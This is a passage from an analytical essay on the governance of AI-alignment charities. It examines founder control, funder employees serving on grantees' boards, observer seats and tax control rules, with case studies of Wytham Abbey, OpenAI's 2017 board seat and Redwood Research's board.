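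The boards failed to find out for several reasons. One organization had a whistleblowing policy, but its leader controlled the process. At another, the leader settled important matters in informal conversations, and a board that included staff then approved them. Uninvolved directors wouldn't notice things even if a leader didn't hide them. Staff also had reason to wait for someone else to act first, since the first person to threaten to resign takes the biggest risk.

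The people Wise interviewed wanted boards to survey staff anonymously, with the answers going straight to the directors, and to start written reviews of the leader early. They also wanted one director to take charge of a suspected problem, preferably someone who had fired people and worked with lawyers. Independence alone isn't sufficient. One interviewee, who had seen incompetent directors make things worse, thought boards should worry less about conflicts of interest and more about skill.

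These accounts describe ways oversight can fail, but they can't show how often it does. Wise looked for organizations where the leadership had gone wrong, and published no replies from the leaders. One person had also seen an employee accuse a leader of being dangerous, and thought the board was right to keep the leader. A commenter knew of an organization that went wrong because of an unethical employee. The chief executive didn't feel able to dismiss the employee without a long formal process.

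### Founder's syndrome

Management writers use the term founder's syndrome for the problems that arise when a founder keeps making the decisions after the organization has outgrown that arrangement. Staff take every question to the founder, directors see themselves as the founder's helpers, and nobody prepares a successor. Much of the writing on it is consultants' advice and accounts of single organizations, which are poor evidence of how common the syndrome is or whether founder-led charities do worse than others.

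Founders can keep control without bad intentions. *Bad actors are not the main issue in EA governance*, by the founder of the EA Good Governance Project, lists four ways that leadership fails: bad actors, well-meaning people who lack competence, capable people who share the same blind spots, and the right people following bad practices. Shared blind spots are a particular danger on a board of the founder's friends, who probably joined because they already agreed with the founder. One of Wise's interviewees thought self-deception was much more common than deliberate lying among people who see themselves as altruistic.

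Startup investors often take board seats in exchange for their money, so a founder who keeps raising money may eventually lose control of the board. Charity founders don't face this check, because they can raise millions without giving up any board votes.

### When the charity is one person's project

A reader who replied to Karnofsky's essay on boards thought his picture suited large charities better than small ones, because many small organizations begin as one person's mission and become shells that soon close if that person leaves. The reader thought directors should mostly support the founder or stay neutral, and that their real job is to close the charity when its donors would want that and pass on the remaining money in an orderly way. The reader also saw a difficulty with this, since the chief executive, rather than the donors, picks the directors.

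The objection is convincing for a charity with three employees, one grant and a research plan that nobody else would pursue. Staff who spoke to Wise made a similar point, that most effective altruism organizations have no assets except their people, who can leave and start again. One of them had told the board of a plan to resign unless the leader left, and was glad to have done it.

The threat of a staff walkout gives a founder much less leverage when the charity has money. If MIRI's employees had walked out at the end of 2024, its reserves would have stayed with the charity. MIRI's example also suggests that a charity can separate its founder from the top job, although the handover there is only partial. Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, still chairs the board, while Bourgon runs the organization.

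Public cases of an alignment charity's board removing its founder are hard to find. The closest case is OpenAI, which is vastly larger and whose staff had a financial stake in the company. In November 2023, four directors of its controlling nonprofit dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive and a co-founder, with little explanation. Nearly all the employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors left the board. The directors had enough votes to remove him but hadn't secured the support of the staff, whose departure could have left the nonprofit in control of a company with almost no employees.

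A nonprofit needs an independent board to close in an orderly way as much as it does to dismiss a founder. Directors who can't bring themselves to replace a friend are unlikely to find it easier to end that friend's project and everyone's job with it. Donors' wishes are also the wrong test, because directors owe their loyalty to the nonprofit, and a donor who has lost faith can stop giving. Directors who take closure seriously would agree in advance what result should trigger it and which charity should receive the assets. They would also have to raise the subject while the nonprofit can still pay final salaries and settle the lease, which probably means before the founder is ready to give up.

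## When a funder's staff sit on a grantee's board

A funder that wants influence over a nonprofit before it loses faith and stops giving can ask for a funder seat, a place on the board for someone who works for the funder or represents it. A board made up of the founder's friends could gain a lot from adding a funder's employee, because the employee doesn't owe the seat to the founder and has probably studied the organization more closely than the other directors. But the employee still works for the funder, whose interests differ somewhat from the grantee's.

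### Two duties in one person

If six charities each ask for $4 million and the funder has $10 million to give, a grantmaker has to compare them and tell the funder which would use the money best. Most will get less than they wanted. A director is supposed to help one charity get the money it needs, so someone with both jobs has to judge the charity against its rivals while also being on its side. This conflict of loyalty arises even if the person earns nothing from the board seat and has no friends at the charity.

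The Gates Foundation's *Board Service Policy and Guidelines* sets rules for staff who join grantees' boards. It dates from May 2010 and was still on the foundation's website in September 2025, though the foundation may have newer internal rules. The foundation tells its staff that, as directors, they owe the grantee more loyalty than they owe the foundation as employees, even though it put them on the board and pays their expenses. The foundation also pays their salaries and decides on their promotions, so a director's legal duty can conflict with their career interests.

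In one of the foundation's two examples, a grantee is settling its strategy for the year. One option would be better for the grantee's long-term health, and another fits the foundation's own strategy much more closely. An alignment charity might face this choice if its researchers were best at theory but its main funder had become more interested in testing commercial AI models. The funder's employee on the board would have to vote for theory if that were better for the charity.

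The charity needs money, and the funder may not renew a grant for theory. It might then be in the charity's interest to follow the funder's preference simply because the funder holds it. The directors have to decide how much to accommodate the funder, and the director who works there is badly placed to help, because the others may take this director's opinion as a hint about the next grant even if it isn't meant as one.

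Recusal doesn't clearly resolve the conflict of interest when a funder's staff sit on a grantee's board. The Gates Foundation requires its staff to withdraw from a grantee's board discussions about the foundation's own grants and contracts. A discussion of strategy may fall outside that rule because it isn't formally about a grant, even if everyone present is thinking about one.

In the other example, a grantmaker on a grantee's board learns something damaging that the foundation would want to know before giving more money. A director must generally keep the organization's private information confidential, so the grantmaker can't pass it on unless the grantee agrees.

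Suppose an employee of the main funder sits on the board of the imaginary charity with two departing researchers. In May the board hears in confidence that the second researcher is about to leave. In June the funder will decide whether to renew a $3 million grant, and the charity's application, written in March, names that researcher as project leader.

If the director tells colleagues at the funder that the project's leader is leaving, that breaches a duty to the charity. If the director recommends the grant without mentioning the departure, the funder pays for a project that is losing its leader, even though one of its own employees knew. Inventing a reason to recommend against the grant would mislead the funder and hurt the charity. Withdrawing from the decision is more honest, but colleagues will wonder why the person who has handled this grant for two years has stepped aside. The best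 course is to persuade the board to tell the funder, though the chief executive may resist that.

A funder can avoid most of this by planning ahead. It can keep its director out of decisions about the charity's grants from the first day, so that the director's withdrawal from those decisions reveals nothing. It can also use the grant agreement to require the charity to report the departure of any named researcher within two weeks. The funder then gets the news without anyone breaking a confidence, whether or not it has a seat on the board.

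### Claire Zabel's two roles

One grant led to public debate about this problem. Claire Zabel, a grantmaker at Open Philanthropy, joined the board of Effective Ventures Foundation UK in July 2019. In November 2021 she was the key decision-maker on an Open Philanthropy grant of about £15 million to the charity for Wytham Abbey, a manor house near Oxford that became a conference venue.

Zabel confirmed both roles when someone asked her about them in public. She replied that large funders commonly serve on the boards of organizations they support, and that the leaders of both organizations knew about her position. She said she had joined the board partly because she expected each role to help her in the other, including when she investigated grants to Effective Ventures. She received no pay as a director.

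Her main critic in the discussion assumed that everyone had acted in good faith. He objected to having one person on both sides of a transaction worth more than £10 million, and he thought Open Philanthropy could easily have given the investigation to someone else. A defender replied that this would have defeated the purpose of the seat. If Open Philanthropy wanted to make better grant decisions using what Zabel learned on the board, it would gain little by keeping her out of them.

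The defender's reply explains why a funder might want the arrangement, but it raises the problem of confidentiality. The information Zabel learned as a trustee belonged to the charity, and Open Philanthropy could use it only if the charity agreed. The charity's leaders knew about her dual role, which suggests that they accepted some sharing, but it doesn't show that they would have let her use a particular piece of bad news against their application.

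Another defender thought the seat added very little to Open Philanthropy's power, because a funder of that size could already put pressure on Effective Ventures. In this view, the seat mostly made the influence visible. That is partly right, since a charity's trustees are public, unlike its phone calls with a funder. But many readers were surprised to learn about Zabel's two roles, and even a commenter who found the arrangement reasonable thought both organizations should have disclosed it at the start.

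### The case for funder seats

Young (2023) continued the argument in a May post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *It is good for EA funders to have seats on boards*. He wrote that he used to think funder seats were a bad idea. Several people whose judgment he trusted had told him he was plainly wrong, so he set out their case, using Zabel as one example, and invited objections.

His best argument is that a board seat improves oversight. The funder can ask questions while a decision is still open, when it might otherwise hear about it months later in a funding meeting. This would help a thin board in particular, because a grantmaker who has investigated the charity knows things that the chief executive didn't put in the board papers. But a seat could also weaken oversight, because with the main funder in the room, the chief executive is in effect raising money at every board meeting and may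 be slower to admit that a project is failing.

Young also thought that a funder with a seat might attach fewer conditions to its money. For example, $52 million of Resolution's grant from Coefficient Giving depends on hiring and computing needs. A charity might well prefer a director it can argue with to a list of conditions drawn up a year earlier. But conditions have the advantage that both sides can read them, and a funder that sets them could still ask for a seat.

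Not everyone shared Young's view that funder seats are normal, especially in America. One participant in the earlier argument over Zabel knew of many investors on company boards but no funders on charity boards. However, the Gates Foundation's rulebook lists several organizations on whose boards its staff had served, including the Global Fund and GAVI, which pay for disease treatment and vaccines in poor countries. Those boards are much larger than any alignment charity's, so a funder's director makes up a smaller share of the board.

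Shakeel Hashim compared funders with major investors in companies, who take board seats to see how the business is using their money and to have some control over it. Another commenter, who posts as Larks, drew a closer parallel with private equity firms, which buy companies with outside investors' money and whose employees often sit on those companies' boards. Those employees owe duties both to the company's other shareholders and to the outside investors. Zabel was in much the same position, because she was recommending how to spend other people's money, chiefly that of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna.

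### The case against

A commenter who posts as Jason raised the most careful objections. He weakly agreed with Young overall but thought that anyone with both roles must understand that the duties differ and be ready to recuse themselves or even resign.

Someone answered that Zabel had no conflict, because recommending a grant to a good organization is a grantmaker's job. The reply, in the fuller thread of *It is good for EA funders to have seats on boards*, drew on the Charity Commission's guidance that trustees are not there to serve a charity's funders. A grantmaker owes the donor a neutral assessment of every proposal. The best advice to the donor may therefore be bad for the charity, and one person can't fully perform their duties to both on the same grant.

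Jason accepted the comparison with private equity but thought charities differed in two ways. The investors in a private equity fund are usually sophisticated people who know that the fund's employees will join boards and want them to. They also want the same thing as the company, which is to make money. They may disagree about how to make it, but they can measure how much was made.

A charity and its funder have no such common measure. If the funder's employee persuades an alignment charity to drop its theoretical work, no later figure will show whether the change served the charity or only the funder. This seems to be the strongest objection to the business analogy, because it makes disloyal advice very hard to distinguish from good advice that happens to suit the funder.

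Another commenter, ezrah, was comfortable with Zabel's single seat but worried about charities where several directors and executives have ties to the same funder. A charity like that looks independent from the outside but works more like a subsidiary of the funder. Its staff and other donors may be relying on independence it doesn't have.

A comment on *Updates to the Effective Ventures US board* pointed out that all four directors of Effective Ventures' American charity were current or former Open Philanthropy staff. Eli Rose still worked there, while Nick Beckstead, Zachary Robinson and Nicole Ross had left. The commenter called this a "conflict of interest nightmare" and thought a central organization of the effective altruism movement needed a more varied board. Effective Ventures said it was still looking for more directors.

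Former employees of the funder no longer depend on it for a salary, and some leave on bad terms, so counting them the same as current staff overstates the funder's control. But they may still have friends there and share its view of which work matters. If everyone on a board has worked for the funder, nobody is likely to ask whether that view is wrong.

### Conflicts a donor can waive

Organizations sometimes waive a conflict, meaning they know about it and let the person act anyway. Jason's test for a legitimate waiver is whether it comes from someone entitled to give it. In Zabel's case, he thought the ultimate donor could waive the conflict. The donor was entitled to neutral advice about the grant but could prefer advice from someone who knew the charity from the inside.

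Jason would probably not accept a waiver if the money came from a charity that raises it from the public, because asking every donor would be impractical. A donor's permission also means little if the donor doesn't know what they are permitting. For a grant as large as the one for Wytham Abbey, Jason thought the donor needed to know about Zabel's dual role.

A donor's waiver addresses only the donor's side of the conflict. Moskovitz and Tuna could accept biased advice about their own money, but they couldn't release Zabel from her duty to Effective Ventures. Only its other trustees could manage the conflict on the charity's side, for example by excluding her from discussions where her job was relevant.

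The argument for waivers has also weakened as Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, has taken on more donors. Open Philanthropy's 2025 page *Governance* describes an affiliated public charity that houses multi-donor funds, and the two it names are for lead poisoning and economic growth. If a similar fund paid for alignment research, a grantmaker on a grantee's board would need the consent of every donor in the fund, some of whom might never have heard of the grantee.

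### How many seats are too many

Jason, a commenter, was close to neutral about one funder-linked director on a board of five and leaned against having one on a smaller board. This is one person's rule of thumb, but it makes sense because one recusal can easily leave a three-person board unable to act. ARC's board is too small to meet Jason's standard. Redwood's board, which has had funder-linked directors, was also too small in early 2024, when it had four members.

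A charity can also limit how much money it takes from a funder, rather than the funder's board seats. GiveWell, which recommends charities to donors, says in *The Relationship Between GiveWell and Coefficient Giving* that Tuna chairs Coefficient Giving and sits on GiveWell's board, while GiveWell's chief executive, Elie Hassenfeld, sits on Coefficient Giving's. But Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures cap their support for GiveWell's operations at 20 percent of its operating expenses. GiveWell could survive losing that support, so its other directors can disagree with Tuna more safely. Few alignment charities could raise 80 percent of their operating expenses from other sources.

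### What funders allow their staff to do

Large funders' written rules about board service differ most over whether the person who handles a grant may join the grantee's board.

The Gates Foundation lets staff represent it on an organization's board only in certain situations, such as when the foundation is creating the organization or is a significant source of its funding. It defines significant as a grant of more than $20 million or more than half of the organization's funding in any year. The employee needs written approval and training, takes no board fees, and can't have worked for the grantee in the previous 12 months. Managers review each seat every year and ask, among other things, whether the grantee has found other funders and independent directors.

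An employee who manages a grant can't sit on the grantee's board unless the foundation's chief executive approves. The foundation generally keeps this exception for new organizations it is setting up, where the employee can join the first board while recruiting other directors. It never allows its representatives to form a majority of a grantee's board, or to hold a veto or special voting rights.

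The William and Flora Hewlett Foundation is more permissive. Its *Conflict of Interest Policy* (2020) allows staff to serve at a grantee with the president's permission, which is granted only if the service wouldn't compromise the foundation's interests. An employee with permission can apparently recommend a grant to that organization after disclosing the tie again, and the foundation's board must record the disclosure in its minutes. The foundation forbids staff to use personal influence in favor of an organization they are tied to, but it exempts approved board service from that ban.

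In September 2025, the public policy of Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) had no section on serving on nonprofit boards and didn't mention board observers. By June 2026, Coefficient Giving had added a section that generally discourages board service, especially with grantees and potential grantees. It allows service under certain conditions, which the public text doesn't list. Both versions summarize an internal policy, so staff may have had such a rule earlier.

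| Funder | Can staff join a grantee's board? | Can the person handling the grant join? |
|---|---|---|
| Gates Foundation, 2010 | Yes, in certain situations and with written approval | Only if the chief executive approves, usually at a new organization |
| Hewlett Foundation, 2020 | Yes, with the president's permission | Apparently yes, with permission and further disclosure |
| Open Philanthropy, 2025 | Not addressed in the public policy | Not addressed in the public policy |
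| Coefficient Giving, 2026 | Discouraged, but possible under certain conditions | Not addressed separately |

Zabel's role in the Wytham Abbey grant would have needed special permission under the Gates rules, and she probably wouldn't have received it, because Effective Ventures was almost ten years old. Hewlett's president could have approved the role. Coefficient Giving would now discourage it but might not forbid it.

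The Gates rule seems the best of these for alignment charities. It lets a funder contribute an experienced director while a different employee judges the grant. Its weakness is that the two employees may work closely together, so the director could influence a renewal without ever discussing it. A funder with a small AI team would also struggle to find a second person who understands the research and doesn't report to the first.

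### Board observers

Coefficient Giving encourages staff who are thinking of joining a charity's board to consider becoming board observers or giving the charity detailed feedback instead. A board observer attends meetings but has no vote and none of a director's legal duties, such as loyalty to the charity. The observer may tell the funder what happened at a meeting unless a confidentiality agreement prevents it.

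An observer seat removes the conflict of loyalty because the observer owes loyalty only to the funder. The directors at least know whose interests the observer represents. They can ask the observer to leave while they discuss the next grant application or take legal advice. A sensible board would agree in writing when the observer should leave and what the observer may repeat.

A small board has one fewer director if the funder's representative attends as an observer instead. An observer doesn't count toward a quorum, can't vote to replace the chief executive and has no legal duty to ask about the accounts. Yet an observer who speaks for the source of most of the charity's budget may have as much influence as a director. Unlike a director, the observer wouldn't breach a duty by putting the funder's interests ahead of the charity's, because the observer's job is to represent the funder.

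The Gates Foundation asks its staff to consider alternatives before they join a grantee's board. The foundation can nominate an outside expert as its representative, ask for copies of the papers that directors receive, or set up a separate advisory board for funders. An outside expert has a director's full duties but doesn't depend on the foundation for a salary, so they are under much less pressure to please it. For a small alignment charity with too few directors, such an expert may be the most useful thing a funder could offer, if the funder can find one who isn't already on several other boards.

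### The tax rule on control

American tax law gives some funders another reason to limit their seats. A private foundation generally has to pay out about 5 percent of the value of its investments each year for charitable purposes, and it owes a 30 percent tax on any shortfall. Grants normally count toward this payout, but a grant to an organization the foundation controls generally counts only if the recipient spends the full amount on charitable work by the end of its following tax year and meets some technical conditions. Without this rule, a foundation could meet its obligation by moving money into a charity it controlled and leaving it unspent.

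The test for control is whether the foundation and its insiders, by combining their votes and positions of authority, could make the organization spend money or prevent it from doing so. Insiders include the foundation's directors, officers and major donors, and their close relatives. The test doesn't require a majority. Two insiders on a board of four could block any payment by creating a tie, and two on a board of five could block large expenses if the bylaws require four votes to approve them. A single insider with a veto over the budget would also have control.

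The Gates Foundation refuses vetoes and special voting rights as well as majorities because it wants its grants to count toward its payout. It also worries about tipping, when a very large grant causes a charity to fail the public support test and become a private foundation. Holding too many board seats could put at risk the safe harbors that funders rely on in such cases.

The payout rule applies only to private foundations, such as Gates, Hewlett and Good Ventures, and not to public charities or the donor-advised funds they manage. According to Coefficient Giving's *Our Structure*, its staff recommend grants from both kinds of source, so one grantmaker could recommend two grants to the same charity and the rule would apply to only one.

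The rule is hard to apply even to Good Ventures, which in 2025 had no employees and relied on Open Philanthropy's staff. Those staff worked for a separate company, with Tuna as its chair and Moskovitz on its board. Tax lawyers would have to say whether a vote by one of those employees on a grantee's board counts as a vote by Good Ventures. Either way, one ordinary seat on a board of five is well short of control. The rule protects the payout requirement but does little about a single director's divided loyalty.

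### The OpenAI seat

In March 2017, Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $30 million to OpenAI, mainly to get a seat on its board. OpenAI was then a nonprofit research group less than two years old, and the money was to be spread equally over three years. Karnofsky, then Open Philanthropy's executive director, joined the board, where he and one other director were to oversee OpenAI's work on safety and governance.

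Open Philanthropy (2017) said that the case for the grant depended on this partnership, not just the money. OpenAI had first asked about funding for safety research, and Open Philanthropy responded with the larger proposal. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week, which is far more time than most outside directors give. He expected to argue for alignment research, early analysis of policy problems and good basic research.

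Open Philanthropy was less worried than usual about making a grantee dependent, because OpenAI had other large sources of money. For the same reason, the board seat gave Open Philanthropy influence that its share of the budget might not have. At most alignment charities, by contrast, the main funder already has plenty of influence, and a seat adds information and a legal duty.

When OpenAI started, it stressed distributing AI widely. Open Philanthropy thought this might reduce the risks, but that it might also be important to keep some breakthroughs secure. By 2017 Open Philanthropy no longer saw a clear disagreement with OpenAI about strategy, though it expected that new ones might arise. If one had arisen, Karnofsky would have faced the first of the Gates Foundation's examples. He would have owed OpenAI his honest view of what was best for its mission, while his own organization planned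 to ask in its reviews whether the partnership had made a concrete difference to what OpenAI did.

Personal ties made Karnofsky's position more delicate. Open Philanthropy disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were also its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Karnofsky was joining the board that oversaw his housemates' employer. The disclosure let readers judge these ties for themselves, which they couldn't do when the Wytham Abbey grant became public, but it didn't make him more independent of the people he was supposed to oversee.

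Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, doubted that the exchange was really about oversight. By his count, the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined, but he thought it was too small to matter much to OpenAI. He concluded that OpenAI was getting an endorsement as a safety project, and that the two organizations were validating each other.

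Hoffman was inferring motives from the size of the grant, and Open Philanthropy could have wanted real oversight while OpenAI also benefited from its endorsement. But he identified a drawback that is mostly missing from the other arguments about funder seats. A respected funder on a board reassures outsiders, who may assume that someone is watching closely even if the funder has one vote and can't tell them what it sees.

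Confidentiality makes it hard to judge what Karnofsky's board seat achieved. A person who later discussed it with him said that Karnofsky had made room for safety and governance concerns and encouraged OpenAI's other leaders to spend time on them, but conceded that it is difficult to show what any one director changed. Supporters of the grant have suggested that it led to improvements they can't describe because of confidentiality agreements, and critics can't check this. A funder that takes a seat to learn how an organization works may be unable to share most of what it learns.

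### A director who joined a funder

At MATS, which trains new alignment researchers through a ten-week fellowship with experienced mentors, a board member later went to work for a funder. In December 2025, the MATS website profile *Michael Aird* listed Aird as the board's secretary while he was working at RAND, a research institute. He later became AI program director at Longview Philanthropy, where he leads the AI grantmaking, according to Longview's *Michael Aird*. In 2026, MATS listed him in both roles.

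Longview didn't place him on the board, so the usual reasons for a funder seat don't apply. It isn't clear that Longview funds MATS, since MATS's *Financial Transparency* lists no gift from Longview in 2024 or 2025. Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures supplied about $20.0 million of the $20.9 million in cash gifts that MATS listed for 2025. About $4.6 million of that came from Good Ventures, a private foundation, and the rest came through two public charities, so the payout rule would have applied to less than a quarter of the $20.0 million.

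But a donor list can miss Longview's influence, because a gift made on its advice could be listed under the donor's name or a donor-advised fund's. *AI safety funder bulletin* estimates that Longview will direct about $350 million toward AI safety in 2026, up from about $60 million in 2025. That would make it the second-largest funder in the field, and MATS is an obvious candidate for some of the money.

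If MATS asks Longview's donors for a grant, Aird would need to recuse himself at both organizations. MATS has a conflict of interest policy, but neither its profile of Aird nor Longview's mentions a recusal arrangement. He could leave MATS's board meetings while the other directors discuss the application. Recusal would be harder at Longview, because he leads the team that would normally assess the application. His team members would know that their boss is on the applicant's board, so the decision should go to someone who doesn't report to him.

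If Aird recused himself only from MATS's application, he would still owe loyalty to MATS while judging proposals from other organizations that train alignment researchers and want money from the same donors. He would also know MATS's plans and could hardly avoid comparing those proposals with them. Longview could give all grants for research training to someone else, but that might be a large part of his job. Otherwise, Aird could leave the board and advise MATS informally. MATS would lose a director who knew the organization before he had any money to recommend, but Longview's donors would get a comparison less affected by his ties to MATS.

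## Redwood Research and its main funder

Redwood Research had a funder seat on its board from its first year. When it started in Berkeley in 2021, its three board members were Nate Thomas, the chief executive; Paul Christiano, who had proposed one of its first projects; and Holden Karnofsky, co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, Redwood's largest donor. Karnofsky was also Redwood's treasurer and Christiano its secretary, according to its tax returns on ProPublica.

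Formally, this was a better board than most new charities have. Neither outside director depended on Thomas for a salary, and together they had the votes to replace him. But Redwood had about ten staff by October 2021 and took in $13.9 million that year, so it was soon larger than the tiny organizations for which Karnofsky thinks two or three trusted directors are enough.

### The grants and the office

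Open Philanthropy recommended four grants to Redwood in 2021, totaling $9.42 million. In August 2022 it recommended another $10.7 million over 18 months, and it later added $5.3 million. Accounts of the case usually give its support as $10 million in 2021 and $10 million in 2022. The FTX Future Fund also promised $6.6 million, which Redwood never received.

Nick Beckstead investigated the 2021 grants, so Open Philanthropy did not ask Karnofsky to assess a charity he helped govern. The Gates Foundation normally requires this separation. But it was weak in this case, because Karnofsky, Redwood's treasurer, was also one of the two people running Open Philanthropy, where Beckstead worked.

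Redwood also ran Constellation, a shared office of about 30,000 square feet. According to an early recruitment post, *Redwood Research is hiring for several roles*, people from the Alignment Research Center, MIRI and Open Philanthropy often worked there. In June 2023 Open Philanthropy gave $3 million toward the office, which about 20 organizations were using by then. The grant page, *Constellation*, disclosed that some Open Philanthropy staff worked there too.

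Open Philanthropy was Redwood's donor and also its customer, because it paid Redwood for office space. One of Open Philanthropy's leaders was also a Redwood director. Grantmakers who share an office with a grantee can find out that a project has stalled long before anyone writes a report. They also make friends there, which can make it harder to turn down the grantee's next application.

The tax test for public support doesn't reveal this kind of dependence. Redwood received $35.3 million in contributions from 2021 to 2024, and Open Philanthropy's listed grants equal roughly 70 to 80 percent of that, depending on whether the Constellation grant counts. Redwood's 2024 tax return on Siviq classes about 62 percent of its support as public, probably because much of the money passed through public charities.

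### The critique of March 2023

At the end of March 2023, an anonymous group published a long critique of Redwood on the Effective Altruism Forum. Two members of the group described themselves as technical AI safety researchers, one with more than four years' experience and one junior. The others had spent a lot of time in the Bay Area's AI safety community. The group thought signing their names would be professionally unwise, and told readers not to assume that they were unbiased or had nothing to gain. Redwood saw a draft before publication.

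The critics pointed to Karnofsky's seat, the shared office and some personal ties. They wrote that two of Redwood's leaders had, or had once had, relationships with an Open Philanthropy grantmaker, and that a Redwood director was married to a different grantmaker. They didn't name any of these people or explain what kind of relationships they meant.

They then compared Redwood's funding with that of similar groups. By their count, Redwood had received just over $21 million in about two years, including $1.27 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Among the nonprofit labs that Open Philanthropy had funded, only OpenAI had received more. The Center for AI Safety had $5 million to last more than a year, and Jacob Steinhardt's research group at UC Berkeley had $1.1 million over three years. The Center for Human-Compatible AI, also at Berkeley, received about $3 million a year from all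 sources. The critics estimated that Redwood had 3.5 times as much funding as that center, and they didn't think Redwood's research was 3.5 times better.

That ratio is too high, because a third of Redwood's money was for Constellation. The remaining $14 million over two years is about 2.3 times the center's funding. The critics acknowledged that the two organizations had similar numbers of people working on catastrophic risks from AI, and that Redwood paid two to three times what academic labs do. Much of the remaining gap may therefore be the cost of hiring researchers outside a university, and that cost isn't evidence that the grantmakers were lenient.

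The critics wrote that poorly controlled conflicts of interest might partly explain why such a young organization received so much funding, and that Redwood's closeness to Open Philanthropy might bias the funder's evaluation of it. They also argued that Redwood had less reason to publish because its main funder could already see its plans and talk to its staff.

The argument about publishing is the more convincing of the two because it doesn't assume that anyone is biased. Other donors need papers to learn what a funder can find out by asking a researcher over lunch. But the critics gave other reasons why Redwood published few papers. Much of the research was meant to guide Redwood's own next steps, and some of its leaders worried about publishing weak results.

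The critics also reported, from conversations with current and former staff, that Redwood had dismissed people with little warning and that many had burned out. Someone who had worked there described a similar experience in the comments. The critics recommended formal and informal ways for staff to complain. It isn't known whether any of these complaints had reached Karnofsky or Christiano.

### The replies

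Thomas replied under his own name and shared many of the concerns. He thought Redwood's most important error had been trying to grow too quickly, and he regretted that this had given some employees an unexpectedly bad experience. Karnofsky and Ajeya Cotra, an Open Philanthropy grantmaker, had raised the problem with him several times. He had expanded anyway because he feared that waiting for a clearer research plan would slow Redwood's learning, and he now thought this was a mistake. He disagreed with parts of the critics' account of the research and pointed out that a third of the money was for Constellation. One commenter noticed that he didn't discuss the ties to Open Philanthropy.

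Thomas's admission is the best available evidence of what Karnofsky's seat achieved. Karnofsky understood Redwood's main problem and told the chief executive about it, which is more than directors on most thin boards do. But Redwood kept growing. Karnofsky and Christiano could have voted to limit hiring, and Open Philanthropy could have made slower growth a condition of a grant. Thomas didn't say when the warnings came, whether Karnofsky gave his as a director or as a funder, or whether the board formally discussed them. Karnofsky himself advises directors to look closely at any decision that doubles the workforce, and Redwood's research staff ranged between 6 and 15 people in its first two years.

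One commenter disagreed with critics who saw the board seat as a drawback, arguing that it is normal and responsible for funders to take seats at organizations they support. The commenter added that venture capitalists had been criticized for not doing so at FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in November 2022. The comparison supports taking board seats to get information, which FTX's investors lacked. Open Philanthropy had the information about Redwood, so the harder question is whether it acted on what it knew.

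Steinhardt, who advised Redwood and received money from Open Philanthropy, thought the critics' method would make any ambitious research program look bad in its early years. He was more critical of Open Philanthropy, which he thought had passed over several academics who were obvious candidates for grants, and he suspected it of a bias against academia.

Neel Nanda, an alignment researcher, doubted that funding Redwood had left less money for anyone else. He argued that Open Philanthropy had more money than it could easily give away but was short of grantmakers' time. Steinhardt answered that Redwood had used that time too, probably far more than most grantees, because of the board relationship. An Open Philanthropy grantmaker who had recently taken on much of its technical safety work replied that nobody had decided against Steinhardt's academics. The grantmaker said they had been slow to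 contact the others because they had been busy with applicants who had lost FTX money.

This exchange identifies a kind of favoritism that recusal wouldn't prevent. Even if a grantmaker steps aside from a decision about a friend's charity, the funder is still more likely to consider a charity its staff see every day than a professor whose name is on a list. The charity has this advantage even if everyone judges both fairly.

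### What is documented and what is inferred

Public documents confirm Karnofsky's seat, the grants and the shared office. The account of the warnings about growth comes from Thomas, and it is fairly strong evidence because it reflects badly on him. The claims about personal relationships come from the anonymous critics. A commenter asked who the people were, whether the relationships overlapped with the grant decisions, and whether the grantmakers involved could have influenced them. Without those answers, the relationships show only a risk of bias.

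The claim that closeness impaired Open Philanthropy's judgment is an inference from the ties and the size of the grants. Testing it would require comparing how Open Philanthropy assessed Redwood with how it assessed a similar group its staff didn't know. Large grants to a new organization could also reflect confidence in its founders, or the belief, common before FTX collapsed, that the field had more money than good projects.

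### The board after the critique

Christiano left the board in June 2023 and Karnofsky in November. Redwood's tax return lists no reasons, so the timing doesn't show that the critique prompted either departure. Thomas stepped down as chief executive that year and chaired the board. Buck Shlegeris, the chief technology officer, succeeded Thomas as chief executive, and both Shlegeris and Cotra joined the board.

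| Date | Directors | Chief executive | Director employed by the funder |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2022 | Thomas, Christiano, Karnofsky | Thomas | Karnofsky |
| End of 2023 | Thomas, Shlegeris, Cotra | Shlegeris | Cotra |
| End of 2024 | Thomas, Shlegeris, Ammon Bartram | Shlegeris | None known |

Redwood Research's undated biography *Ajeya Cotra* describes her as a board member who leads Open Philanthropy's grantmaking on technical research into AI risks. A director with that job had more direct influence over grants in Redwood's field than almost anyone else at the funder. If she also handled Redwood's own grants, her position was much like Claire Zabel's at Effective Ventures. Neither Redwood nor Open Philanthropy has published how it divided those responsibilities.

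By the end of 2023, every Redwood director was paid by either the charity or its main funder. Redwood had paid Shlegeris and Thomas that year, and Cotra worked for Open Philanthropy. California's 49 percent limit would probably have ruled out such a board, but Redwood is a Delaware corporation.

The most recent board confirmed by a tax return is the one at the end of 2024, after Cotra had left. With all extensions, Redwood's 2025 return was not due until mid-November 2026, so public records do not yet confirm who is on the board now. Cotra's biography still calls her a director, so it is not a reliable source for where she works today.

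### Constellation becomes a separate charity

Constellation became a separate nonprofit corporation in 2023, and its tax exemption dates from January 2024, according to Holdings. Redwood gave it a $4.34 million grant that donors had restricted to the office, along with other assets, according to Cause IQ's *Constellation Research Center*. In 2024 Redwood transferred another $250,000 in cash and about $430,000 of building improvements.

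The separation meant Redwood's directors no longer had to oversee both a research group and their funder's workplace. It also gave Thomas two roles, which Redwood Research's *Nate Thomas* lists as chair of Redwood and chief executive of Constellation. He has since given up the chief executive job, according to The Org's *Nate Thomas*, which calls him a founder and advisor.

At the end of 2024, while Thomas chaired Redwood's board and ran Constellation, Redwood's assets included $426,334 labeled "due to/from Constellation", apparently a debt that Constellation owed Redwood. James Bregan, Redwood's unpaid secretary and treasurer, drew his salary from Constellation, so he was poorly placed to press for repayment if the two charities disagreed.

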